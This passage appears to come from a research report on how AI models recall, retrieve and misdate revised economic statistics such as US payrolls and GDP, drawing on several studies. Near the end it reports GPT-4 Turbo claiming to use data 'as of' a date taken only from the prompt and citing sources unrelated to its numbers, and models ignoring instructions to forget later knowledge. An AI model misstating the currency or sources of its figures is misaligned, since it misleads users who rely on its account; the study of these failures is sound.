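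They scored this as the percentage of old answers before the change minus the percentage after it. A perfect model gets 100, and one that ignores the date gets 0. In two other conditions, they also stated in the prompt when the old rule had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
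| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Even the larger models hardly changed their answers when given only dates, but they were almost perfect when given an explicit end date. The models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may draw the conclusion from dates alone more often. Still, the result suggests that attaching a release date to every figure may not be enough. "BLS reported 228,000 in April 2025" gives a careful reader a reason to look for something newer, but a model that fetches the sentence may just repeat the number.

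A notice such as "BLS replaced this figure in May 2025" would probably work better. Archives like the St. Louis Fed's already hold the necessary dates. But a release page can't include a replacement date when it first goes online, so the agency would have to add one later.

Smaller models may not act on a warning even when they can produce it themselves. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify the medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it still wrongly answered 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without a document.

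The alternative is to filter out old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tried a rule that gives each document a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions a replacement

With accurate dates, the rule reduced the share of answers that were wrong because of an old document by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but that share was still between 53 and 61 percent. The gains were small without dates, and with wrong dates the rule never selected the up-to-date document.

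Accurate dates can be hard to get for revised statistics. A website may update its copy of a discontinued series, which gives old data a new date. Ranking pages by similarity to the question can also favor the wrong page, as it does for job growth in March 2025. A ranking rule has to weigh similarity against recency, while a query to the BLS database would retrieve the row for March directly.

### When there is nothing to look up

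Some models run without web access, and some figures aren't in any database a model can reach. The OECD also warns that useful access to official statistics is moving to premium assistants and paid interfaces, though the data remain free. People without those services may have to rely on whatever a model recalls.

A model that must never produce a number itself has to decline in all these cases. Declining would have been right for the offline Llama model that gave four different sets of growth rates for 1973, but as a general rule it would prevent many good answers. Interest rates, for example, aren't revised, so a model that has learned a well-known one can give it safely if the user names the date.

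Rounding helps with some revised figures but not others. The benchmark revision published in February 2026 changed the total number of US payroll jobs, over 150 million, by only about half a percent, so a rounded total from memory would still have been accurate. But "about 200,000" for the monthly gain in March 2025 would have sounded cautious and been three times the current figure.

A system that normally looks figures up needs a rule for failed lookups. If the database is down and the model gives a figure from memory instead, the user has good reason to think the figure came from the database, and may check it less carefully than one from an ordinary chatbot. The system should report that the lookup failed before it offers anything else, and should label any figure it gives from memory as remembered.

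## How far official figures move, and whether the movement can be foreseen

Even if a model looks up a figure correctly, the agency may change it next month. The model could warn that the figure may be revised, but this is informative only if revisions to that series are large enough to matter and someone can estimate their size in advance. The same warning would be true of both US GDP and the unemployment rate, although revisions to GDP are far larger.

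### US GDP growth

Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared the advance, second and third estimates that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a month apart with each other and with the latest figures, for the quarters from 1999 to 2022. Their main measure is the mean absolute revision, the average size of a revision regardless of its direction:

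mean absolute revision = (1/n) × Σ |later estimate − earlier estimate|

The table gives revisions to real (inflation-adjusted) quarterly growth in percentage points. The growth rates are annualized, so they show how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at the same pace as in that quarter.

| Estimates compared | Mean absolute revision | Mean revision |
|---|---|---|
| Advance to second | 0.45 | 0.10 |
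| Advance to third | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Advance to latest | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Second to latest | 1.18 | −0.08 |
| Third to latest | 1.19 | −0.17 |

The two months of data added between the advance and third estimates of GDP growth change the figure by half a percentage point on average, but hardly bring it closer to the latest figure. Most of the revision comes later, when BEA gets tax records and census data and changes its definitions. A model would therefore be wrong to treat a third estimate as much safer than an advance one, except over the next few weeks.

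Individual revisions vary widely around the average. Revisions from the advance to the latest estimate have a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. If they follow a normal distribution, as Fixler and colleagues' tests suggest GDP revisions roughly do, 90 percent of them fall within about 2.6 points of zero (1.645 × 1.56). Quarterly growth that BEA first reported at 2.0 percent could then easily end up anywhere between −0.6 and 4.6 percent.

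BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) gives similar averages for 1996–2022 and reports that the early estimates got the direction of change right 95 percent of the time. This is an easy test, because the economy grows in most quarters and a forecaster who always predicted growth would also score well. The early estimates correctly placed growth above, near or below its trend about 78 percent of the time.

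Revisions rarely reverse the direction of growth, but a reversal can matter a lot. In its annual update of September 2024, BEA (2024) revised quarterly growth for 2019–2023 by an average of 0.3 points and reversed its direction in only one of the twenty quarters. Growth in the second quarter of 2022 went from a decline of 0.6 percent to an increase of 0.3 percent. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the earlier data had shown two consecutive quarters of decline, which is a popular definition of a recession. A chatbot's statement that US output shrank for two consecutive quarters in 2022 matched the official figures until September 2024 and contradicted them afterwards. According to Kitco's *US economic growth, corporate profits revised higher in 2023* (2024), a BEA official told reporters that the overall picture of the economy was unchanged. That is a fair description of the five years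 as a whole, but it leaves out the change that matters to someone asking about early 2022.

Early revisions have also become smaller. In 2015 and 2016 the Census Bureau began sending BEA advance figures on foreign trade and inventories, which BEA had previously projected for the last month of each quarter. Fixler and colleagues compared the five years before 2015 with the five years after. The average revision to exports between the advance and second estimates fell from 1.69 to 0.42 points, and the average revision to current-dollar GDP between the advance and third estimates fell from 0.70 to 0.39. BEA (2026) reports that the average revision to real growth between the advance and third estimates was 0.52 points for 2000–2024 and has more than halved since 2010–2014.

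A warning based on the 25-year average would therefore exaggerate how much the figure is likely to be revised in the next two months. We don't know whether the larger, later revisions have shrunk too, because the quarters since the 2023 comprehensive update haven't been through another one.

### Britain's pandemic years

British and American revisions to quarterly growth can't be compared directly, because the United States annualizes its growth rates and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) doesn't. An American revision of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to about 0.3 points in a British table.

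In February 2021, the ONS first estimated that the UK economy had shrunk by 9.9 percent in 2020. It had revised this to 9.3 percent by the summer of 2022, then changed it to 11.0 percent that August and announced a figure of 10.4 percent on 1 September 2023. Anyone who expected the next revision to go in the same direction as the August 2022 one would have been wrong.

In September 2023, the ONS also raised its estimate of UK growth in 2021 from 7.6 to 8.7 percent. It attributed much of the change to fuller annual data on what businesses had spent and held in stock, which it didn't have for the earlier estimates. For comparison, estimates of US annual growth move by an average of 0.37 percentage points between the first full-year estimate and the latest one, according to Fixler and colleagues.

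The ONS revised growth up for both years, so the effect on the size of the economy was larger than either revision. It had estimated that output at the end of 2021 was 1.2 percent below its pre-pandemic level, and now put it 0.6 percent above. Many articles written before September 2023 say that the British economy still hadn't recovered by the end of 2021. A model trained on them could repeat that conclusion without quoting a figure, and the user would have no number to check.

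### Payroll benchmarks

The annual benchmark revision to US payrolls changes between its preliminary and final versions. The preliminary figure for March 2024 comes from HR Brew (2025), and the other figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

| Benchmark month | Preliminary | Final, unadjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
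| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | due February 2027 | due February 2027 |

The preliminary figures aren't seasonally adjusted, so they should be compared with the unadjusted figures in the middle column. The estimated cut shrank by 220,000 jobs for March 2024 and by 49,000 for March 2025. Comparing −911,000 with the more widely quoted −898,000 would make the March 2025 change look like only 13,000.

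Two cases are too few to establish how far a preliminary estimate usually moves. But if the March 2026 estimate moves by no more than the March 2024 one did, the final revision could be anywhere from −299,000 to +141,000, so even its sign is uncertain.

Even the downward revision for March 2025 barely changed total employment. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports that benchmark revisions over the prior ten years averaged 0.2 percent of total employment in absolute terms. The effect on job growth is much larger. The February 2026 release reduced estimated growth during 2025 from 584,000 jobs to 181,000 and changed the January 2025 figure from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000.

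The Bureau of Labor Statistics' benchmark revisions are weak evidence of a lasting upward bias in the first figures. Nine of the twelve final revisions from March 2014 to March 2025 were downward, but if up and down were equally likely, nine or more would still be downward about 7 percent of the time. The average revision was −152,000, with a standard error of roughly 104,000. Earlier revisions are also little help in predicting the next one. The revision for March 2022 was +506,000, after −7,000 the year before, and the preliminary revision for March 2026 is −79,000, after two of the largest cuts on record.

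### Series that hardly move

*Forecasting in the Fog*, the August 2026 paper that counted revisions to payrolls and GDP, covers six US series from 2000 to 2026.

| Series | Average count per observation | Observations ever revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between 10-year and 2-year Treasury yields | 1.0 | 0% |
| Unemployment rate | 1.9 | 58% |
| Consumer price index (CPI) | 5.0 | 97% |
| Real GDP | 10.3 | 99% |
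| Price index for personal consumption (PCE) | 10.7 | 99.7% |
| Payroll employment | 12.9 | 99.7% |

The paper describes these counts as numbers of revisions, but the Treasury series, which nobody revises, has a count of 1.0. The counts therefore seem to include the first published value. If so, the ranking stays the same, but a typical unemployment figure has about 0.9 revisions, a GDP figure 9.3 and a payroll figure 11.9.

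Figures that are revised often can change very little. Nearly every CPI observation is revised at some point, but the revisions to annual inflation have a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points and never exceed 0.35. A model that attached a revision warning to every annual CPI inflation figure would almost always be right, but the warnings would give users almost no useful information.

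A series with few revisions isn't necessarily accurate. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which, unlike the payroll survey, has no yearly count to correct it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, compared with about 122,000 in the payroll survey. The unemployment rate is revised little mainly because BLS gets little new information about past months. A user who is warned about revisions to payrolls but not to unemployment could easily conclude that unemployment is measured more accurately.

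GDP's components are revised more than GDP itself. The table uses Fixler and colleagues' figures to compare revisions from the advance to the latest estimate for a few components. The last column divides the standard deviation of the revisions by that of the growth rate, which shows how large the revisions are relative to the series' usual variation.

| Component, real growth | Mean absolute revision | Revisions relative to normal variation |
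|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| Consumer spending on services | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| Consumer spending on nondurable goods | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| Consumer spending on durable goods | 4.08 | 0.40 |

Durable goods such as cars have by far the biggest revisions here, but spending on them also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Revisions for nondurables such as food and clothing are smaller but obscure more of the actual change in spending. The average revision to investment in structures, such as offices and factories, is 8.31 percentage points, so its first published growth rate is nearly useless as a precise number.

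Local and industry figures are also less stable than national ones. BLS reports that the preliminary benchmark revisions for March 2026 averaged 0.4 percent across the states, compared with 0.1 percent nationally. In the national figures, a downward revision of 154,600 retail jobs was nearly offset by an upward revision of 135,100 jobs in transportation and warehousing. The revision therefore noticeably changes the answer to a question about retail jobs, even though it barely changes total employment.

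### A 15-point revision to GDP growth

*Forecasting in the Fog* reports a largest revision to annual GDP growth of 15.1 percentage points, and its revisions have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Both figures are hard to reconcile with BEA's record, in which even annualized quarterly rates are revised by an average of 1.2 points.

The likely explanation is a change of base year. BEA expresses real GDP in the prices of a reference year, which moved from 2012 to 2017 in the comprehensive update of 2023 and was still 2017 in the 2024 update. Moving to a later year's higher prices raises every figure in the series by a similar proportion, so growth rates barely change if both levels come from the same vintage, but a growth rate calculated across vintages is meaningless. Suppose real GDP was 20,000 last year and 20,400 this year in old prices, which is growth of 2 percent. If the new prices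 are 10 percent higher, this year's figure becomes 22,440. Dividing that by the 20,000 first published for last year gives growth of 12.2 percent, and comparing this with the correct 2 percent shows a false revision of −10.2 points.

The paper's average revisions fit this explanation. A later base year makes real GDP figures larger but price indexes smaller, because it resets the index to 100 at a later date. Mixing vintages should therefore make first-published GDP growth look too high and first-published inflation too low. The average revisions are −1.8 points for GDP and +1.4 points for the PCE price index, the two series that BEA rebases. Revisions to CPI and payrolls, which were not rebased, have standard deviations of only 0.1 and 0.4 points.

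Quoting the 15.1 points as the size of a revision would therefore be a mistake. A system that automatically estimated revision risk from archived data could make the same mistake and warn users that a growth rate of 2 percent might really be −13 percent.

### News and noise

Knowing the typical size of a revision is enough to give a range. Predicting a particular revision, including its direction, is much harder, and whether it is possible depends on how the agency's first estimate goes wrong. The economists N. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro described two ways this can happen in *News or Noise* (1986).

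Let P be the first published figure and X the true value, and suppose the agency eventually publishes X. The revision is R = X − P.

Under *noise*, the first print is the truth plus an unrelated error:

P = X + e, so R = −e

An unusually high first print is then more likely than not to contain a positive error, so the agency will probably revise it down. Under *news*, the first print is already the best possible forecast of the truth, and the revision comes from information that arrived later:

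X = P + n, so R = n

Here the revision, n, is unrelated to anything the agency knew at the time, including the first published figure, P, so a high first figure is as likely to be revised up as down.

To tell the two apart, a researcher can collect past first prints and their revisions and fit a straight line:

R = a + bP + remainder

The slope b is the covariance of R and P divided by the variance of P. Under news it is zero. Under noise it is

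b = −Var(e) / (Var(X) + Var(e))

Suppose the true growth rate has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. Then b = −1 / (4 + 1) = −0.2. If a first print is 3 points above average, the best guess is that the agency will revise it down by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points.

Even in this favorable case, the line predicts revisions poorly, accounting for only a fifth of their variance. Correcting every first print this way reduces the typical error from 1 point to √0.8, or about 0.9.

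Revisions that reflect new information (news) can look like corrections of measurement error (noise) when they are compared with final values. Suppose first prints have a variance of 3 and the news, which is uncorrelated with them, has a variance of 1, so that final values have a variance of 4. The covariance between the revision and the final value is 1, so regressing the revision on the final value gives a slope of 1/4. A researcher would find that the agency had underestimated the size of most booms and slumps, and might suspect that it was too cautious. But nobody can use this pattern to predict a revision, because it depends on the final value, which isn't available yet.

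Fixler and colleagues' figures put a rough limit on how well the first print of US GDP growth could predict its own revision. The latest growth rates have a standard deviation of 5.20 points and the revisions 1.56. If every revision were pure noise, the slope of the revision on the first print would be −1.56² / (5.20² + 1.56²), or about −0.08, and a first print 3 points above average would imply a downward revision of just 0.25 points. But the collapse and rebound of 2020 inflate the 5.20. With a standard deviation of 2.5 for growth in calmer times and 1.5 for revisions, the slope would be −0.26 and the expected downward revision about 0.8 points, which would be worth knowing if the revisions really were noise.

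### What tests have found

Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to US gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, were large but mostly not forecastable. When the preliminary estimate showed no growth, the 80 percent range for the final figure ran from −2.8 to +2.8 percent. The same calculation with Fixler and colleagues' standard deviation gives a range of about −2.0 to +2.0 percent.

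Later studies reach different conclusions about how predictable revisions are. In *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements* (2005), Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright found that US GDP revisions were only very slightly predictable, but that information available at the time could account for about half of the variability of revisions in Britain, Italy and Japan. In *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved* (2008), S. Borağan Aruoba found that revisions to major US series did not average zero and were predictable when the first figures came out. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the answer can change with the sample period, the later vintage that counts as final and the information used in the forecast. Since predictability also differs between countries, a rule for US GDP shouldn't be applied to British GDP without a separate test.

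Fixler and colleagues favor the news explanation, writing that the differences between vintages come mostly from new information rather than systematic measurement error. They also find no average revision to GDP that differs significantly from zero. This finding rules out a large constant bias but not noise, since the average revision in the worked example is also zero even though a fifth of the variation is predictable.

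The most direct recent evidence comes from Kuang's work on inflation, which turns a forecast of a first release into a range for a later one. The method includes a regression of the revision on the first release, with a separate constant for each calendar month. Kuang compared it with a simpler version that combines past forecast errors and past revisions as if they were unrelated. The comparison uses an interval score, which is the width of each range plus a penalty for values outside it, so lower scores are better.

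| Series | Revision predicted from first print and month | Revision treated as unrelated | Later values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 4.13 | 4.42 | 46 |
| CPI without food and energy | 3.08 | 2.92 | 46 |
| PCE | 3.01 | 3.20 | 21 |
| PCE without food and energy | 2.67 | 2.87 | 21 |

Prediction improved the score by 6 or 7 percent for three of the series and worsened it by 5 percent for the fourth. Some of the gain may come from the calendar month rather than the first published figure. The movement seems slightly predictable, though the samples are small. The target was also the change in three-month inflation, which is far more sensitive to new seasonal factors than the annual rate most people quote.

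In Kuang's data, the supplied forecast for PCE inflation without food and energy pointed to a clear slowdown in June 2025, and the simpler version gave a 98.4 percent chance that the later data would show one. The later release showed a slight acceleration instead.

Longer records of past revisions helped in Kuang's tests, but only when the agency's revisions still followed the same pattern. In a simulation, adding 200 older revisions improved the average score from 4.01 to 3.86. When the older revisions followed a pattern one percentage point higher than the current one, the score worsened to 5.02, and the ranges that should have contained 90 percent of later values contained only 83 percent. Better source data have changed the pattern of BEA's actual revisions, though by making early revisions smaller, not by shifting them in one direction.

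In February 2026, BLS published the previous and revised job changes for each month of 2025. A line fitted to the revisions against the previous figures has a slope of −0.32, meaning that an extra 100,000 jobs in the earlier figure went with a further cut of 32,000 on average. This is weaker evidence of noise than it may appear, because dropping just January and October changes the slope to −0.20. All twelve revisions also came from a single release, and most of the earlier figures weren't the first published estimates. It would be rash to forecast next year's revisions from this one episode.

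### Foreseeing a benchmark from other data

Economists have often estimated a benchmark revision before BLS publishes it, using the same insurance records that BLS uses. According to CBS News' *The U.S. labor market added 911,000 fewer jobs than earlier reported*, economists had forecast a cut of roughly 800,000 jobs before the preliminary figure of 911,000 came out in September 2025. Before the final figure came out in February 2026, they expected a cut of between 750,000 and 900,000, based on updated records, according to Reuters. By then they also had BLS's preliminary estimate. The final cut was 862,000.

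This success is compatible with the revision being "news" in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense, which concerns what the agency could have known on the day of the first release. In April 2025 nobody had a full count of that March's jobs, which became available over the following months. A revision may therefore be quite predictable half a year after a figure comes out, even if nobody could have predicted it on the day.

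A figure's age affects what a model can usefully say about it. A first published figure in April supports only a general range for how far it may be revised. By September, BLS has published an estimate of the error in the employment level, including its direction, but this estimate does not appear in the payroll table itself.

### Turning points

Average revisions are least reliable as a guide when the economy changes direction. Fixler and colleagues find that advance estimates of GDP gave much the same picture as the latest ones, with a few exceptions, including the early quarters of the 2008 recession and the pandemic. The economist Dean Baker (2026) sees the same pattern in payrolls. In *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, he points to an upward benchmark revision of 752,000 in 2006, at the peak of the housing boom, and a downward one of 902,000 in 2009. Users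 probably care most about the figures at such times, when a range based on ordinary years would be too narrow.

The large cuts for March 2024 and March 2025 don't fit this pattern, because the economy was still growing without an obvious turning point. Baker's preferred explanation is immigration. Employers may have included workers without legal status when they answered the survey but left them out of their insurance filings. The gap shrank as immigration fell, which would explain why the preliminary figure for March 2026 is so small.

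The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary research on the 2025 revision is partly consistent with the immigration explanation, since it found that firms had reported fewer workers to the insurance system than to the survey. But it also found that firms that didn't answer the survey had lower employment in the insurance records than firms that did, which immigration doesn't obviously explain. The industry figures are mixed too. Baker notes larger than average downward revisions in hotels and restaurants. But in construction, which also employs many immigrants, the preliminary downward revision was 0.4 percent, smaller than the national 0.6 percent. The largest was 2.3 percent in information, a sector that includes publishing and software.

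The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If immigration caused the gap, benchmark revisions should stay small as long as immigration stays low. If the main problem was which firms answered the survey, another large cut could come in any year when the firms that don't answer are doing worse than those that do.

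## Whether a model knows how old its figure is

How likely a figure is to change depends on its vintage, meaning when it was published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has replaced its figure of 228,000 for US job growth in March 2025 three times. The later figure of 67,000 is likely to change only slightly, because the main benchmark revision is over. A model answering from memory has to recall the vintage as well as the number, and tests suggest that it often can't.

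### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered

The most direct evidence comes from *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board paper that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, without web access. The researchers asked the model for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s on the unemployment rate, four-quarter consumer price inflation, and the annualized quarterly growth of real GDP and industrial production. They asked for the fully revised value of each figure ten times and averaged the answers.

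The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points for four of the decades.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's recent unemployment figures were nearly exact. Its GDP figures tracked recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

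Part of the contrast arises because unemployment changes slowly, so a model that only roughly identifies the year will still be close, while GDP growth can jump by several points between quarters. The larger errors in early decades may partly reflect a more volatile economy as well as a shortage of text about those years. Revisions could also matter. BLS barely changes its unemployment and annual inflation figures, so most documents agree on them, but documents may give several different numbers for one quarter's GDP growth. Four series are too few to separate these explanations.

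The test doesn't show whether the model would have expressed uncertainty, because the researchers told it to give a single number even if it had to estimate. They added this instruction after early versions of the prompt produced many ranges and failures to answer. Crane and colleagues reproduce one answer in full, about the first published growth rate for the last quarter of 1945. Without recalling a published figure, the model reasoned from the end of the war and pent-up consumer demand to a range of −2 to −5 percent, and answered −3.5.

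### A blend of two vintages

Crane and colleagues also asked for the first print of GDP growth, then compared both sets of answers with the published figures for 1980–2019. They fitted each set with a weighted average of the first print and the latest figure:

asked for the latest figure: answer ≈ 0.41 × first print + 0.59 × latest figure
asked for the first print: answer ≈ 0.66 × first print + 0.34 × latest figure

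A model that fully distinguished the vintages would have weights of 0 and 1 in the first line, and 1 and 0 in the second. Claude's weights moved in the right direction when the question changed, so Claude had some information about vintages. But the wrong vintage still had a large weight in both cases.

Suppose the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first reported growth of 2.0 percent for a quarter and now reports 3.0 percent. Asked for the latest figure, the model would answer

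0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0 = 2.59

BEA publishes growth rates to one decimal place. If none of its releases gave 2.6 percent for that quarter, the model has reported a figure that no agency published, even though it comes from two official figures.

A grader who accepts only the latest figure would mark 2.59 as wrong, though it is closer to 3.0 than BEA's first estimate was. The answer is hard to classify for those who treat outdated recall and invention as different faults. A checker would call it invented because it matches nothing in the archives, but it does have sources, and more text with the revised figure might move it toward 3.0. People who see the fault as a missing date couldn't repair the answer by adding one, because "BEA reported 2.6 percent" is false whatever date follows. Those who think models should look figures up would say the model shouldn't have answered from memory, since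 a query would have returned 3.0.

The same weights would make a model understate revisions. If asked for the first print in this example, it would answer 2.34. Someone who asked for both figures and subtracted would conclude that BEA had revised growth by 0.25 points, when the real revision was 1.0. With these weights, the revision calculated from the model's answers is always about a quarter of the real one, so those answers would be a poor guide to how much BEA revises GDP figures.

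The 2.59 is only an illustration, because the equation behind it typically misses the model's answer by 1.4 points. A looser version, with a constant and weights that needn't add up to one, predicts 3.06 for the latest figure and 2.80 for the first print, though the gap is still 0.25. The evidence for blending is a modest improvement in fit. The latest figure alone explains 70.8 percent of the variation in the model's answers, and adding the first print raises this to 74.2 percent.

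Averaging ten runs also hides how each answer came about. If the model gave 2.0 in 41 percent of runs and 3.0 in the rest, the average would be 2.59, but every answer would match a real vintage. The standard deviation would be about 0.5 points. The model's GDP answers for the same quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.8, which doesn't rule out such a split. The equations also left out the vintages between the first and the last. BEA revises most GDP figures many times, and a model that correctly recalled one of the middle values would appear to be blending the first and the last. To settle this, researchers would have to compare individual answers with every archived vintage.

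For recent decades, the model was more accurate on first prints than on revised values. When Crane and colleagues asked for first prints from the 2010s and compared the answers with them, the model's error was 0.55 points, about half the 1.07 points for the latest figures. They suggest that online news may explain this, because it concentrates on new releases. For the 1980s and 1990s, the model was slightly more accurate on revised values.

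### Growth in neighbouring quarters

A remembered figure may also contain traces of other periods. To test this, Crane and colleagues asked for the first print of each quarter's GDP growth and told the model not to use data about later quarters. They then compared two quantities:

error(t) = first print(t) − model's answer(t)
surprise(t+1) = first print(t+1) − professional forecast of it made in quarter t

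Nobody could have known the surprise in quarter t, so it should be unrelated to the errors of a model that followed the instruction. A simple comparison showed no relation, but the researchers found one after accounting for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for the growth forecasters expected next. For 1990–2024, excluding the pandemic year 2020, each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter went with an answer about 0.16 points higher. The effect was 0.27 points for 1960–1989, but close to zero for the whole period including 2020.

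Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They think the model is more likely to be smoothing across quarters than to be better than the professionals at predicting the next one. It would be odd if such predictive ability showed up only as errors in recalling the current quarter.

### When the figures came out

To put a release date on a remembered figure, a model also needs to know the release calendar. Crane and colleagues tested this with 13 monthly series, including consumer prices, unemployment, retail sales and housing starts. For each day in a 60-week period starting on 1 January 2014, they told Claude to assume it was 5 pm that day and asked for the most recent month with published data. They asked ten times for each series.

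A series counted as wrong on a given day if more than half of the answers cited a month that the agency hadn't yet published. The consumer price series was wrong on fewer than 7 percent of days, and every other series was wrong less often. But the errors fell on different days, so at least one of the 13 series was wrong on 20.2 percent of days. If the errors were independent, an average rate of 1.7 percent per series would produce that total.

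The opposite error, citing an old month when newer data were out, was more common. It peaked in the days after a release, especially for construction spending, producer prices and housing sales. In some answers, the model called itself "conservative" about whether a release had happened, though the prompt hadn't asked for caution. For two series, the researchers tried a new prompt in which they told the model that both errors were equally bad. Accuracy improved for construction spending and fell for consumer prices, where outdated answers almost disappeared but premature ones increased.

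Some of the mistakes were reasonable. The model predicted that the jobs report for December 2014 would come out on 2 January, a typical release date, but BLS published it on 9 January.

An error of a few days in a figure's date rarely matters, since "April 2025" is enough to identify a payroll release. Linking the number to the right release is harder. A model may correctly date the first report on March jobs to early April but fail to identify whether the 120,000 it gives came from that report or the one in June.

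### More exact recall in GPT-4o

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) report more precise recall. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index on some dates, unemployment rates to a tenth of a point, and precise quarterly GDP growth figures. They found no recall of figures from after the model's October 2023 cutoff.

Crane and colleagues noticed the difference and suggest that it comes from the model or the prompt. Some questions were more demanding than others, but that probably explains only part of the difference. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked whether GDP growth in a quarter was above 2.5 percent, GPT-4o was right about 98 percent of the time. A model with Claude's typical error of about one point would misclassify many more quarters.

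Even exact recall doesn't show that a model knows a figure's vintage. The first published unemployment rate and the latest figure may well be the same number, so the model's answer would be right whichever one it had learned.

Smaller models seem to remember less detail. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*Reading or Remembering?*, 2026) gave seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters only the date of a quarter and asked whether the first published estimate of GDP growth was above 2 percent. The models' AUROC values ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. The usual guessing baseline of 0.5 is too low here, because models that couldn't have seen most of the outcomes scored as high as 0.64, apparently by associating certain periods with strong or weak growth.

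For a fairer comparison, Arunkumar and colleagues used small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. For each quarter, they chose one whose training text ended before the outcome was known. Six of the seven ordinary models clearly beat these small models. But when the researchers compared only quarters within the same year, the ordinary models' scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, too close to guessing to show that they remembered individual quarters. They had learned which years were strong. A model that can't tell one quarter from the next is unlikely to distinguish two vintages of the figures for the same quarter.

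### Answering as of a past date

A user who wants an earlier vintage of a figure might tell a model to answer as if it were that earlier date. Economists often do this when they test models as forecasters, to learn how a model would have done without seeing the outcome.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 while predicting whether quarterly GDP growth would be above 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for later quarters within its training data, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its real cutoff, accuracy was 40 percent. The researchers add that even a drop in accuracy after 2010 would have been weak evidence that the model had ignored later data, since it could have the answer and imitate a worse forecaster.

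In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested the instruction without judging accuracy. They gave a model recent figures for US growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the prompt with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. Both prompts told the model to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that obeyed should give much the same forecasts both times, since it would have the same information.

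They ran this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading open models when the experiments began, all failed for all three variables. The differences were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Given figures from November 2008, the models usually described the start of a recession when they had the real date, but focused more on inflation when they had the 2030 date.

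A model could fail this test without looking ahead, for example by reacting to the year itself or by treating the forecast date as the limit on its knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev checked whether forecasts changed when they replaced one future date with another. This usually mattered much less than moving from the real date to 2030, although Qwen's growth forecasts varied with the season. In a second test, which removed the three-year gap, Qwen's forecast from August 2008 mentioned the fall in oil prices in early 2009, which is hard to explain unless the model used later knowledge.

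The San Francisco Fed's experiment shows how a model performs without the later knowledge. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, without web access. They later repeated the question but gave the model false current dates from 2019 to early 2024. The table compares its forecasts for the current month with the Cleveland Fed's, which are published daily. Error ratios above 1 mean GPT-4 Turbo did worse.

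| Period | Date in the prompt | Ratio of squared errors | GPT-4 Turbo wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 – Apr 2023 | Invented | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 – Apr 2024 | Invented | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 – Jun 2025 | Real | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The researchers took April 2023 as the cutoff, and performance got much worse from that point. The forecasts for the following year also became nearly identical from month to month, regardless of actual inflation.

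For the earlier period, there were signs that the model had used the outcomes. When it was asked to forecast as if it were May 2021, 17.5 percent of its forecasts for May 2022 inflation were 8.6 percent, although inflation hadn't exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years. The actual figure in the August 2025 vintage was 8.53 percent. BLS announced 8.6 percent, without seasonal adjustment, in June 2022, so the forecast may have been memorized from the original news.

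The model's dating was unreliable too. Its first reply in May 2024 began "As of 2024-05-13 07:17:02" and described the forecasts as using economic data up to that date, with BLS among the sources. Its training text had ended months earlier, so the date could only have come from the prompt. Alam and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the sources the model cited and the numbers it gave.

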